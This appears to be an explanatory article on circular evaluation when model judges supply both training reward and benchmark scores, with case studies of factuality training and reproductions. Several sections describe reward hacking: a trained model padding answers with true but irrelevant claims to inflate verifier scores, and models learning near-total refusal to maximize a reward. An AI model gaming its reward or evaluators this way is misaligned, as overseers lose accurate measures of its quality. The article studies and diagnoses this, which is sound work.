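# Is human evaluation needed when a model judge supplies both the reward and the benchmark score?

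## Model judges as training signal and as measurement

A model judge is a language model, or a metric built from one, that scores or compares answers. During training, developers of language models use a judge's score as the reward, which the model is trained to increase. After training, they use a judge's score as the benchmark result that is supposed to show that the model improved.

People used to supply both the reward and the benchmark score, and the main reason to replace them is cost. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers 15 to 25 dollars an hour to check machine-written biographies fact by fact, which came to about 4 dollars per biography. Checking the 6,500 biographies in their larger comparison the same way would have cost 26,000 dollars. Training needs a score for every answer the model generates, so a judge that costs a fraction of a cent and is always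 available is very attractive.

Evaluation is circular when the judge that supplied a system's training reward, or another judge that shares its errors, also scores the trained system. A rising score may then mean that the answers are better or that they fit the judge's mistakes, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### How a score trains a model

The model in training, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and draws one. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores each, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the update pushes the first answer's probability up in proportion to 0.4, pushes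 the last one's down equally hard, and gives the middle two no push. Most set-ups also penalize the policy for drifting from its starting point, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Preference optimization does without live scoring. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and minimizes

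−log σ( β [ log π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ] ),

where π is the policy's probability for an answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model, σ is the logistic function and β sets how tightly the policy stays near the reference. The loss falls when the policy raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. People can supply the choices, but a judge can too. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, sampled ten answers to each prompt, ran an automatic factuality metric on all ten and built a pair from two answers with a wide gap in score.

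Best-of-n sampling is an even simpler way to use a judge. It draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. It matters here mainly because its arithmetic is easy.

All of these methods respond only to the score. If the judge overrates an answer, the inflated score makes that answer more likely, just as a deserved score would.

### How a judge compares two answers

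*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later work follows. The judge is given a question and two answers, and is told to pick the better answer or declare a tie. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer. A win rate of 50 percent against the starting model means no detectable change. A judge can also grade a single answer on a scale, against a reference solution, or against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria.

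Their GPT-4 judge agreed with human votes more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure did much to make model judges respectable. The same experiments also turned up several faults:

- Position. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65 percent of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24 percent. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and to count a win only if both verdicts match.
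- Length. The researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a rephrased copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91 percent of cases, GPT-4 in 9 percent.
- Self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 percent higher than people did, though the data were too thin to establish a bias.

Some of these findings are out of date. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five newer judges and found almost no position effect, at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 would mean always favoring the answer shown first. Three of the judges favored longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored shorter ones. A list of judge biases from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to any particular judge today, and anyone who relies on a judge has to measure that judge's biases.

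### How a claim-based factuality metric works

A single verdict on a whole answer is a coarse way to check facts. ChatGPT's biographies in the *FActScore* experiments contained about 35 facts each, some right and some wrong. Claim-based factuality metrics therefore split an answer into claims and check each one against retrieved evidence. The best known are FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore. VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) introduced in *VERISCORE*, works in four steps.

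1. Extract. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with neighboring sentences for context, and lists the claims that evidence could confirm or refute. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" goes on the list. Advice, opinions and similes do not.
2. Retrieve. Each claim becomes a Google query, and the metric keeps the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results.
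3. Verify. A language model decides whether the results support the claim. Every part has to hold: the founder, the year and the place.
4. Compute. Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of extracted claims.

If an answer makes 20 claims and 15 are supported, its factual precision is 0.75 and its detail level, the number of supported claims, is 15.

The three metrics differ mostly in the first two steps. FActScore extracts every claim in a text and checks it against Wikipedia, which suits biographies and little else. SAFE rewrites vague claims so that they stand alone, filters out the irrelevant ones and checks the rest using Google searches. Song and colleagues built VeriScore because the older extractors kept claims that nobody could check ("I am 1000% better") or needed to check ("3.2 is a number"). SAFE also split one remark about a museum into four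 overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." Each easy true claim raises precision, so a text's score depends partly on how the metric divides it into claims.

"Supported" also means something narrower than "true." Min and colleagues defined support relative to a chosen knowledge source, assuming that the source does not contradict itself and that every fact counts equally. The gap between "supported" and "true" is wider with web search. When Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against the retrieved results, the results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted under 3 percent, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42 percent. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so one minus precision is not quite a rate of false statements, although papers often call it a hallucination rate. Separate evidence is needed to show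 how often the automatic labels match those of careful human checkers.

A model can get a precision of 1.0 by stating one safe fact and stopping. VeriScore therefore adds a recall term, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1. K is the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K = 30, the answer above has a recall of 0.5 and a final score of 0.6, while the one-fact answer scores about 0.06. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses the metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

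### Factual answers that do not help

*Only Say What You Know* labels VeriScore's precision "factuality" and its recall "helpfulness." The second label is an overstatement, because recall counts supported claims without checking whether they answer the question.

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem in early training experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, their model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but nearly useless. They also describe an extreme case in which a model recites the same accurate encyclopedia article in response to every question.

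Any table therefore needs separate columns for factual precision, level of detail, and helpfulness (roughly, whether the response answered the question). Training can raise precision and detail while helpfulness falls. Studies usually measure helpfulness by the win rate from a pairwise judge, so a factuality study often relies on two model judges, each with its own errors.

### Score, quality and shared bias

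Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of the true reward, a bias term and random noise. With two judges in play, one for training and one for evaluation, a slightly different split is more useful:

judge score = true quality + shared bias + noise.

True quality is what the reward was meant to measure. Shared bias is the amount by which both judges wrongly raise or lower the score for the same features of an answer. Noise is everything else, including random variation between runs and biases that only one judge has.

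More test prompts and repeated runs average out random noise but don't reduce the shared bias, and a narrow confidence interval around a win rate doesn't account for that bias either. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues describe it as expected bias growing while expected true reward stays flat or falls, and they reproduced this pattern by planting known biases in a judge.

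One precaution is a held-out judge, meaning a judge or set of criteria used only for evaluation. It helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of the training judge, and choosing a judge from another company does not guarantee that. Soumik showed judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and one in plain prose. Judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all strongly favored markdown, while GPT-4o favored it only slightly. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57 percent of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. The human comparison was small, and these are no longer the newest models. Still, a policy that learned to format heavily under one of those judges would probably also have scored well with most of the others.

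The alternative is a human audit, in which people judge a sample of outputs without seeing the automatic labels. Comparing their labels with the model judge's gives an estimate of the judge's errors. People also have biases, but they are less likely to share the judge's.

### Why agreement before training is not enough

Developers commonly defend a judge by citing its rate of agreement with people, such as the 80 percent above. Those rates come from ordinary answers, whereas training and best-of-n sampling select for answers with high scores. That selection changes how much of a score reflects the answer's merit and how much reflects the judge's error.

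To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose candidate answers have a true quality that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the judge's error follows the same distribution, independently of quality. The score is the sum of the two, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is 1.41. This judge is decent, ranking the better of two random candidates first 75 percent of the time. Its average error over all candidates is zero, so an audit of random answers would find that it neither inflates nor deflates scores on average.

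Suppose the judge now picks the best of 16. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, and the score has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning score averages about 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the score, so on average 1.25 of the winner's 2.5 comes from quality and the other 1.25 from error in its favor.

| Scorer of the winning answer | Average score |
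|---|---|
| The judge that picked it | 2.5 |
| A second judge whose errors correlate 0.5 with the first judge's | about 1.9 |
| A second judge with independent errors | 1.25 |
| True quality | 1.25 |

The middle figure can mislead because half of the first judge's error, about 0.62, reappears in the second judge's score as shared bias. In general, the second judge gives the winner 1.25 × (1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two judges' errors. A researcher who saw the score drop from 2.5 to 1.9 with the second judge might conclude that the check had removed all the inflation, when it had removed only half.

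A random candidate averages zero under every scorer in the table, so the winner is better than a random candidate. The first judge's score correctly shows an improvement but gets its size wrong by a factor of two. An audit has to examine winners to detect this error, because it doesn't appear among random candidates.

The example understates the risk because it draws from a fixed pool of candidates in which error never comes at the expense of quality. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates instead of 16 raises the score to about 4.6, of which 2.3 is real. The inflation grows, but stronger selection from this pool still always improves quality. Training, however, changes the pool. It can lead to kinds of output that were absent when the judge was validated and that raise the score while lowering true quality.

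### The rise and fall of the gold score

At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured that downturn systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality during optimization takes many measurements, and human labels at that scale were too expensive. The researchers instead used a "gold" reward model, a language model with 6 billion parameters that outputs a score, and defined its score as true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

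At first both scores rose. Then the gold score leveled off and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves fit the gold score:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the damage that accumulates later. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the second peaks where log d = α/β − 1. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

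Larger proxies and more training labels gave higher gold scores that declined less. With fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, a proxy barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized by about the same amount as one with 1.2 billion. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was no better with a KL penalty than without it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. This last result may depend on the experimental settings.

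The best-of-16 arithmetic is a special case of a formula in the same paper, in which the real share of a selected score equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of quality plus error. Gao and colleagues note that under this formula the gold score can never fall as the proxy score rises. It did fall, so something besides selection on well-behaved noise must have contributed. They mainly suspect that the proxy was scoring answers unlike any in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy would keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been better.

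The experiment cannot show at what point people would have noticed. The gold and proxy models shared an architecture, and the proxies learned directly from the gold model's labels. The experiment does not measure any gap between the gold model and what people want, as the researchers acknowledge. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and they advise caution about extrapolating to models that could.

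Later work extended the finding without closing that gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse. The paper used win rates from GPT-4, another model judge, as its stand-in for true quality.

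Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much adding preference labels helps. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and best-of-n up to 8,192, they found that the highest gold score a proxy could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken at face value, that formula means that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by about 40 percent. More labels therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before the gold score starts to fall, but that safe distance grows slowly. They list a test with human preferences as future work.

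## A model trained for factuality and scored without human checks

In a 2025 study of factuality, Chen and colleagues at Meta used automatic judges for every reward and every reported score. They started from the observation that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, were less factually precise than their counterparts without one. On six benchmarks of long factual answers, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a factual precision of 38.3 percent, against 51.4 percent for Qwen 2.5 32B. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had 44.7 percent, against 55.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues suspected that developers had trained these reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code and had neglected facts, so they trained one with a factuality reward instead.

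The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. A larger Llama model wrote 7,000 training questions, such as why some materials conduct electricity better than others. The base model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions. The researchers kept the answer with the highest VeriScore precision for each question and trained the model to imitate those answers. They used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning with GRPO, with four answers per question. VeriScore was used in both training stages and then to score the trained model.

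The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, far too slow for this kind of training. The researchers rewrote it to extract and check all of an answer's claims in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds with the checking model running on 32 H100 processors.

### The reward

For an answer with T extracted claims, F of them supported, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J,

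where J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's own answer and 0 if it does not. A response in the wrong format gets −1. Each part of the formula blocks a different shortcut:

- F/(T + 1) is factual precision, with 1 added so that an answer without claims does not cause a division by zero. It penalizes false claims. The added 1 also works slightly against very short answers, since one correct claim earns 0.5 and fifty correct claims earn 0.98.
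- λ · log(1 + F) pays for detail, so that the model does not retreat to a few safe facts. The logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before.
- μ · J pays for answering the question. Without it, the reply about Leon Wildes that turned into a lecture on immigration law would score very well, because its claims were numerous and correct.

The judge for J is the untrained base model. It writes its own answer and then decides whether that answer or the trained model's is better. It is prompted not to verify any facts, and VeriScore checks them instead.

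With λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, the values used for the paper's main results, the relevance bonus can reverse the order of two answers only when their precision terms are less than 0.1 apart. Suppose the Wildes answer makes 20 claims, all supported, and loses the comparison. Its reward is 20/21, or 0.95. A rival answer that is actually about Wildes makes 10 claims, 8 of them supported, and wins the comparison. Its reward is 8/11 + 0.1, or 0.83, so the update favors the first answer. Even so, the bonus changed the outcome of training considerably, perhaps because four answers from one model to one question often have similar precision.

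### Results on six benchmarks

The table gives each score before and after training. GPT-4o decided the win rates by comparing the trained model's answers with the base model's.

| Benchmark | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 → 79.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 → 70.3 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 → 79.7 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4 |
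| Biography | 25.9 → 47.1 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2 → 54.8 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1 |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3 → 77.1 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8 |
| Average, as reported | 45.0 → 68.1 | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4 |

Precision rose by at least 19 points everywhere. The number of unsupported claims in an average answer fell from 22.1 to 10.8, so the trained model made fewer claims overall and got more of them past the verifier. (The six starting figures for supported claims average 24.1, not the reported 23.5, which would make the rise 20 percent instead of 23.)

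The win rates are much less impressive. With a few hundred questions per benchmark, chance alone typically moves a win rate by about three points, and only LongFact and Biography are clearly above 50. The other four average 50.4. On Factory-Hard, where precision rose the most, GPT-4o chose the base model's answers slightly more often. Chen and colleagues claim only that helpfulness did not degrade, which is as much as the win rates support.

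The comparison with DPO shows why they tracked helpfulness as well as precision. They trained another model with DPO on pairs of answers that were matched for length and ranked by VeriScore for precision. It reached 67.8 percent precision, practically the same as the GRPO model, with 25.7 supported claims, but its win rate was 37.8 percent.

### What the helpfulness judge caught

Chen and colleagues then retrained the model with parts of the reward switched off. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

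| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
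| All three, detail weighted more | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The paper's main results come from the model trained on precision and relevance. The detail term was off, so apart from the small effect of the added 1, the model made its extra supported claims without being explicitly rewarded for detail.

The model trained on precision and detail looks better than that one by VeriScore's measures, with the highest precision in the table and nine more supported claims per answer. But GPT-4o preferred the base model's answers about 63 percent of the time. The researchers looked more closely at the answers and found that the model had padded them with general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. Such statements are easy to verify, so the padding raised both precision and detail, which explains why rewarding detail made the model more precise.

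The shortcut they had worried about most, very short answers, did not appear. Even when precision was the only reward, the number of supported claims went up. The model found a different shortcut, which showed up in the win rate because GPT-4o was judging something VeriScore does not measure.

A developer who sees low win rates will naturally add a similar comparison to the reward, as the relevance term does, and that kind of check then loses some of its value. Training now pushes the model to win comparisons against the base model's answers, which is also what the evaluation measures. The 36.9 percent win rate GPT-4o gave the padded model is strong evidence about its quality, since that model's reward included no pairwise comparison. The main model's 54.4 percent is weaker evidence because its reward did include one.

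### How separate were training and evaluation?

| | In training | In evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality method | VeriScore, run in parallel | VeriScore, original version |
| Models that extract and verify claims | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for both | A fine-tuned Mistral model and a fine-tuned Llama 3 model |
| Evidence | Google results | Google results |
| Helpfulness judge | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o |
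| Opponent in the comparison | The base model's answer | The base model's answer |

Chen and colleagues changed the models inside VeriScore, which they present as "partial evidence" that their policy has not simply overfitted to one VeriScore judge. They argue similarly for helpfulness, where the gain held when a frontier model replaced the 8-billion-parameter judge.

The argument about VeriScore has some force. A policy could learn phrasings that cause errors in Llama-3.3-70B in particular, such as sentences from which it fails to extract the doubtful part. Such a gain should shrink when other models do the extraction and checking, and a gain of 23 points remained after that change. We can't tell how much the gain shrank, because the results tables contain only the evaluation version's scores. Running both versions on the same test answers, before and after training, would have shown whether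 the gap between their scores widened.

Changing the models inside a metric cannot remove errors that come from the metric's procedure. Both versions of VeriScore will tend to find support for false claims that are common on the web, and to count obscure true claims as unsupported because they find no evidence. Inconclusive search results were common in Song and colleagues' human labels, so the second error could be frequent. A policy can raise its precision by replacing obscure truths with well-documented ones, and the score would not distinguish this from making fewer false claims. The training and evaluation verifiers also both come from the Llama family, so they are more likely to share misreadings than two unrelated models would be.

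In the ablation, the model exploited the training version of VeriScore by padding its answers, and the evaluation version gave it 74.5 percent, the best precision in the table. VeriScore was correct in a narrow sense, since the padding was true. Only a judge with a different task exposed the exploit. The two versions of VeriScore follow the same rules, so one would expect an exploit that works on one to work on the other.

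The argument about helpfulness is stronger. GPT-4o comes from a different company than the 8B judge and is far more capable. It also used a different prompt, the template from AlpacaEval, a widely used test of how well models follow instructions. If the two judges share a bias, the obvious candidates are formatting and length. Soumik found that GPT-4o was close to neutral on length and favored markdown only slightly, so a large shared bias of either kind seems unlikely here.

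GPT-4o's judgments could not back up the precision figures. In the same experiments, it rated QwQ-32B's answers above Qwen 2.5 32B's in 68 percent of comparisons, although QwQ's precision was 13 points lower. A judge that so often favors the less accurate model offers little protection against false claims. The study has two automatic judges, but its claim that the model became more factual depends on VeriScore alone.

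### No human validation

Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that their study lacks human validation because checking long answers is expensive, citing Min and colleagues' figure of 4 dollars per response, although a modest sample may be affordable at that price. They also warn that training against one verification pipeline may make a model overfit to that pipeline's quirks, and that using different models for evaluation only reduces the risk. No one systematically audited such outputs by hand until another group retrained five factuality methods and checked the results.

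The researchers did read some answers themselves, which is how they found the Leon Wildes reply and learned why the padded model had a low win rate. They also print one pair of answers in full, about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The base model's answer includes an invented deadly riot in 1839 and lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist at the hospital. The trained model's answer drops nearly all such inventions, but it gives the street address twice and adds that the hospital "is equipped to handle emergency situations," which is true of most hospitals. A human audit could have counted how often the trained model replaced an error with a fact and how often with filler.

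### Other degrees of sharing

Other studies of factuality training differ in how closely the reward matches the benchmark. The two match most closely in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), where Mao, Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen reasoning model to give better short factual answers. During training, they made some of its responses begin with the first few words of another model's direct answer, and rewarded correct responses. One dated snapshot of GPT-4o judged correctness using the grading template of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The same snapshot then scored the trained model on SimpleQA with the same template.

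Accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 18.9 to 28.3 percent. It rose from 16.1 to 18.6 percent on AA-Omniscience, another benchmark of factual questions, which Mao and colleagues graded with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a different template. Circular evaluation would produce a larger gain on the benchmark that shares a grader with the reward, but the two benchmarks also contain different questions, and the training may have suited SimpleQA better. Regrading the SimpleQA answers with Gemini would have distinguished between these explanations. The reward was 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know," and accuracy also treats the two alike, so neither measure could show whether the model had become more likely to guess.

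Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, scored one benchmark with the same judge that supplied the reward and two others with a different judge. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reward for long answers and also scored FACTS Grounding, which tests whether an answer stays within a supplied document. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored FActScore and LongFact. They trained two models. For Qwen3-4B, the share of answers with no unsupported claims rose by 32 points under the shared judge and by 35 to 39 points under Gemini. For MiMo-7B, it rose by 44 points under the shared judge and by only 9 to 20 under Gemini. Because the two judges scored different tasks, the comparison does not show whether sharing the judge inflated the scores.

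A more serious problem came from the scoring rules, not the choice of judge. The long-answer reward gave 1 point if every claim checked out and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for thin content and up to 0.2 for bad formatting. A brief, safe answer therefore earned 0.8, while a detailed answer with one unsupported claim earned nothing. The evaluation also counted an answer with no claims as correct. On FActScore, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 5 to 44 percent, but when Wang and colleagues read the answers, they found that the trained model refused about 30 percent of the questions. Refusals may account for much of the gain, though probably not all of them counted as correct, since MiMo refused about 20 percent of the questions and one version of it scored only 10 percent. Refusing is often better than inventing a biography, but it is not the same as writing an accurate one. Gemini's scores didn't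 reflect this difference because the metric itself favored refusals.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, appear at first to have kept the reward and benchmark furthest apart. They avoided searching for evidence during training because it is slow. Before training, they sampled eight answers per question from the base model, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They turned the supported claims into a checklist of facts for each question, and used both the supported and refuted claims to train a small reward model that estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up. The reward combined this model's estimates with two checklist scores, one for covering the listed facts and one for not contradicting them. The benchmarks instead checked every claim against retrieved evidence.

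Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct labeled the claims that Li and colleagues used to build the checklists and the reward model, and it also extracted and verified the claims on all four benchmarks. On FActScore, it used the same Wikipedia index as well. If Qwen systematically misreads some kind of passage, the reward model can learn that error from its labels, and the error will then raise the benchmark score. Gao and colleagues' overoptimization experiments also used one model both to label the reward model's training data and to score the results, but that model was a deliberate stand-in for human judgment. In Li and colleagues' study, the 14-billion-parameter model's increase on FActScore from 46.8 to 61.2 percent is an increase in accuracy as estimated by Qwen.

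Li and colleagues also reported win rates from GPT-4.1, which had no part in the reward. Like GPT-4o's preference for QwQ, these win rates cannot replace a check on facts. When the checklist supplied the only factual part of the reward, precision on the Factory benchmark fell from 0.31 to 0.27. GPT-4.1 still preferred the trained model's answers 81.5 percent of the time, although it had been instructed to consider factuality as well as comprehensiveness. When the truthfulness estimate replaced the checklist, precision rose to 0.49 and the win rate dropped to 15.3 percent.

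| Study | Source of the reward | Scorer of the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | GPT-4o with SimpleQA's template and known answers | The same on SimpleQA; Gemini 2.5 Flash on AA-Omniscience |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | The same on FACTS Grounding; Gemini 2.5 Pro with search on FActScore and LongFact |
| Chen and colleagues | VeriScore with a 70B Llama; 8B Llama as helpfulness judge | VeriScore with other models; GPT-4o as helpfulness judge |
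| Li and colleagues | Checklists and a reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B's labels | Qwen2.5-72B with retrieved evidence; GPT-4.1 for win rates |

The rows are ordered by how directly the reward and the benchmark share a judge, but that order is a poor guide to how much a model can gain by exploiting the judge. Mao and colleagues' reward and benchmark shared a judge most directly, but their grader was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it. In Chen and colleagues' setting, VeriScore has to decide what counts as a claim, what to search for and whether a few search results are enough to settle each claim. A policy can exploit any of those decisions, and replacing the model that makes them helps only where the new model decides differently.

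## Five factuality methods retrained and audited by hand

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained five published methods for making language models more factual, including the one from Chen and colleagues. They compared all five on a common benchmark, then checked 300 automatically labeled claims by hand. According to them, nobody had independently reproduced any of the five before. The methods are:

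- FLAME. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, fine-tune a model on its own answers to factual questions, because training on unfamiliar text can encourage it to invent things. They then run DPO on pairs of answers ranked by factual precision.
- FactAlign. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, use KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer instead of a ranked pair. They also label individual sentences, and a sentence counts as good if the average precision of its claims passes a threshold.
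- KnowRL. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, train with GRPO. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1, with further terms for format and for factual accuracy in the model's reasoning.
- FactGRPO. This is Amatya and colleagues' name for the method of Chen and colleagues, which rewards VeriScore precision and adds a bonus for relevance.
- FAITH. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, estimate whether a model knows the answer to a question and write the estimate into the prompt. Their reinforcement learning reward depends on that estimate as well as on correctness, and a second model then corrects the answers using retrieved passages.

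No base model or test set appears in all five papers, so nobody could tell from the published gains which method worked best.

### Each method in its own set-up

Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method as its paper describes, using the original code, data and models where available, but they could not fully reproduce any of the five methods.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
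| FLAME | Gain in FActScore on biographies over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training (%) | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| FactAlign | Gain in F1 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it answered (%) | 1.9 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 5.7 |
| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies (%) | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| FAITH | Gain in precision from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

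(F1 combines precision and recall, as VeriScore's final score does. The KnowRL row is for the model that Ren and colleagues released.)

FLAME kept about half of its factual advantage. The claim that it gains this advantage without becoming less helpful did not replicate, since GPT-4 Turbo preferred the standard model's answers more than 60 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues never released their reward models, and their judge is no longer available, so substitutes for both may explain part of the gap from the original results.

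FactAlign's released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points of F1, with a 95 percent interval of 1.3 to 4.2. But when Amatya and colleagues retrained from a smaller model, the score got worse. They had left out the general-purpose data that Huang and Chen mix in, and they conclude that the gain depends on it. That explanation looks weak, because in the figures they quote, Huang and Chen lost only 0.4 points without it.

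Retraining reproduced KnowRL's headline number, but that number is the least meaningful in the table because it ignores refusals. On 500 questions, the starting model answered 449 and got 9 right, while the trained model answered 35 and got 2 right. Accuracy on answered questions therefore nearly tripled, from 2.0% to 5.7%.

Ren and colleagues' main results follow a milder version of this pattern, with figures of 2.1 and 2.8 percent instead of the 1.9 and 4.6 that Amatya and colleagues quote. On 300 questions, refusals rose from 20 to 41 percent and wrong answers fell by 20 points. The model didn't know any more than before, since the reported rates work out to five correct answers both before and after training. Ren and colleagues report the refusals openly and reward them on purpose, so that the model admits ignorance instead of inventing an answer.

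A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong answer loses 1, and a refusal earns 1. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is more than a refusal earns only when p is above two thirds. Models that get about 2 percent of SimpleQA right would therefore maximize their reward by almost always refusing. Four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs ended with 97 to 100 percent refusals. A fifth, which used both the paper's learning rate and its initial supervised stage, refused only 0.2 percent of the time, so training does not always produce the behavior the reward favors.

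The FactGRPO run was too limited to refute Chen and colleagues' result. It lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and trained only a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model, whereas Chen and colleagues trained all the weights. The average reward rose only from 0.70 in the first 80 steps to 0.72 in the last 80. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on AlpacaFact, while the number of supported claims fell slightly on both. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a gain far below the published one, and they say that the run shows only what a tenth of the training budget achieves and is not a test of the method.

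One discrepancy is harder to explain by the short run. Chen and colleagues' supervised stage raised biography precision from 25.9 to 36.5 percent before any reinforcement learning. Amatya and colleagues trained on the same 3,000 released examples, but precision on their common benchmark only went from 35.1 to 35.3 percent. On AlpacaFact, the original also gained ten points and the reproduction did not improve. Both groups started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, yet its biography score before training differed by almost ten points. Either the rebuilt supervised stage missed something, or the size of the original gain depends on prompts and scoring settings that the two groups did not share.

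FAITH's reinforcement learning stage helped on two of four datasets, and the gains were smaller than in the original paper. The trained model almost never refused a question, although the method had flagged 17 to 56 percent of the questions in each dataset as unknown to the model.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about the differences between their papers and released code. Only the FAITH group replied before publication. It supplied the missing training data for the correction step, too late for these runs, and confirmed that one configuration was lost. The remaining groups may have simple explanations for some of the other discrepancies. At least one listed discrepancy is mistaken. Amatya and colleagues count the zero weight on detail in Chen and colleagues' released code as a departure from the paper, but the paper's main model also used that setting.

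### One base model, one judge, one verifier

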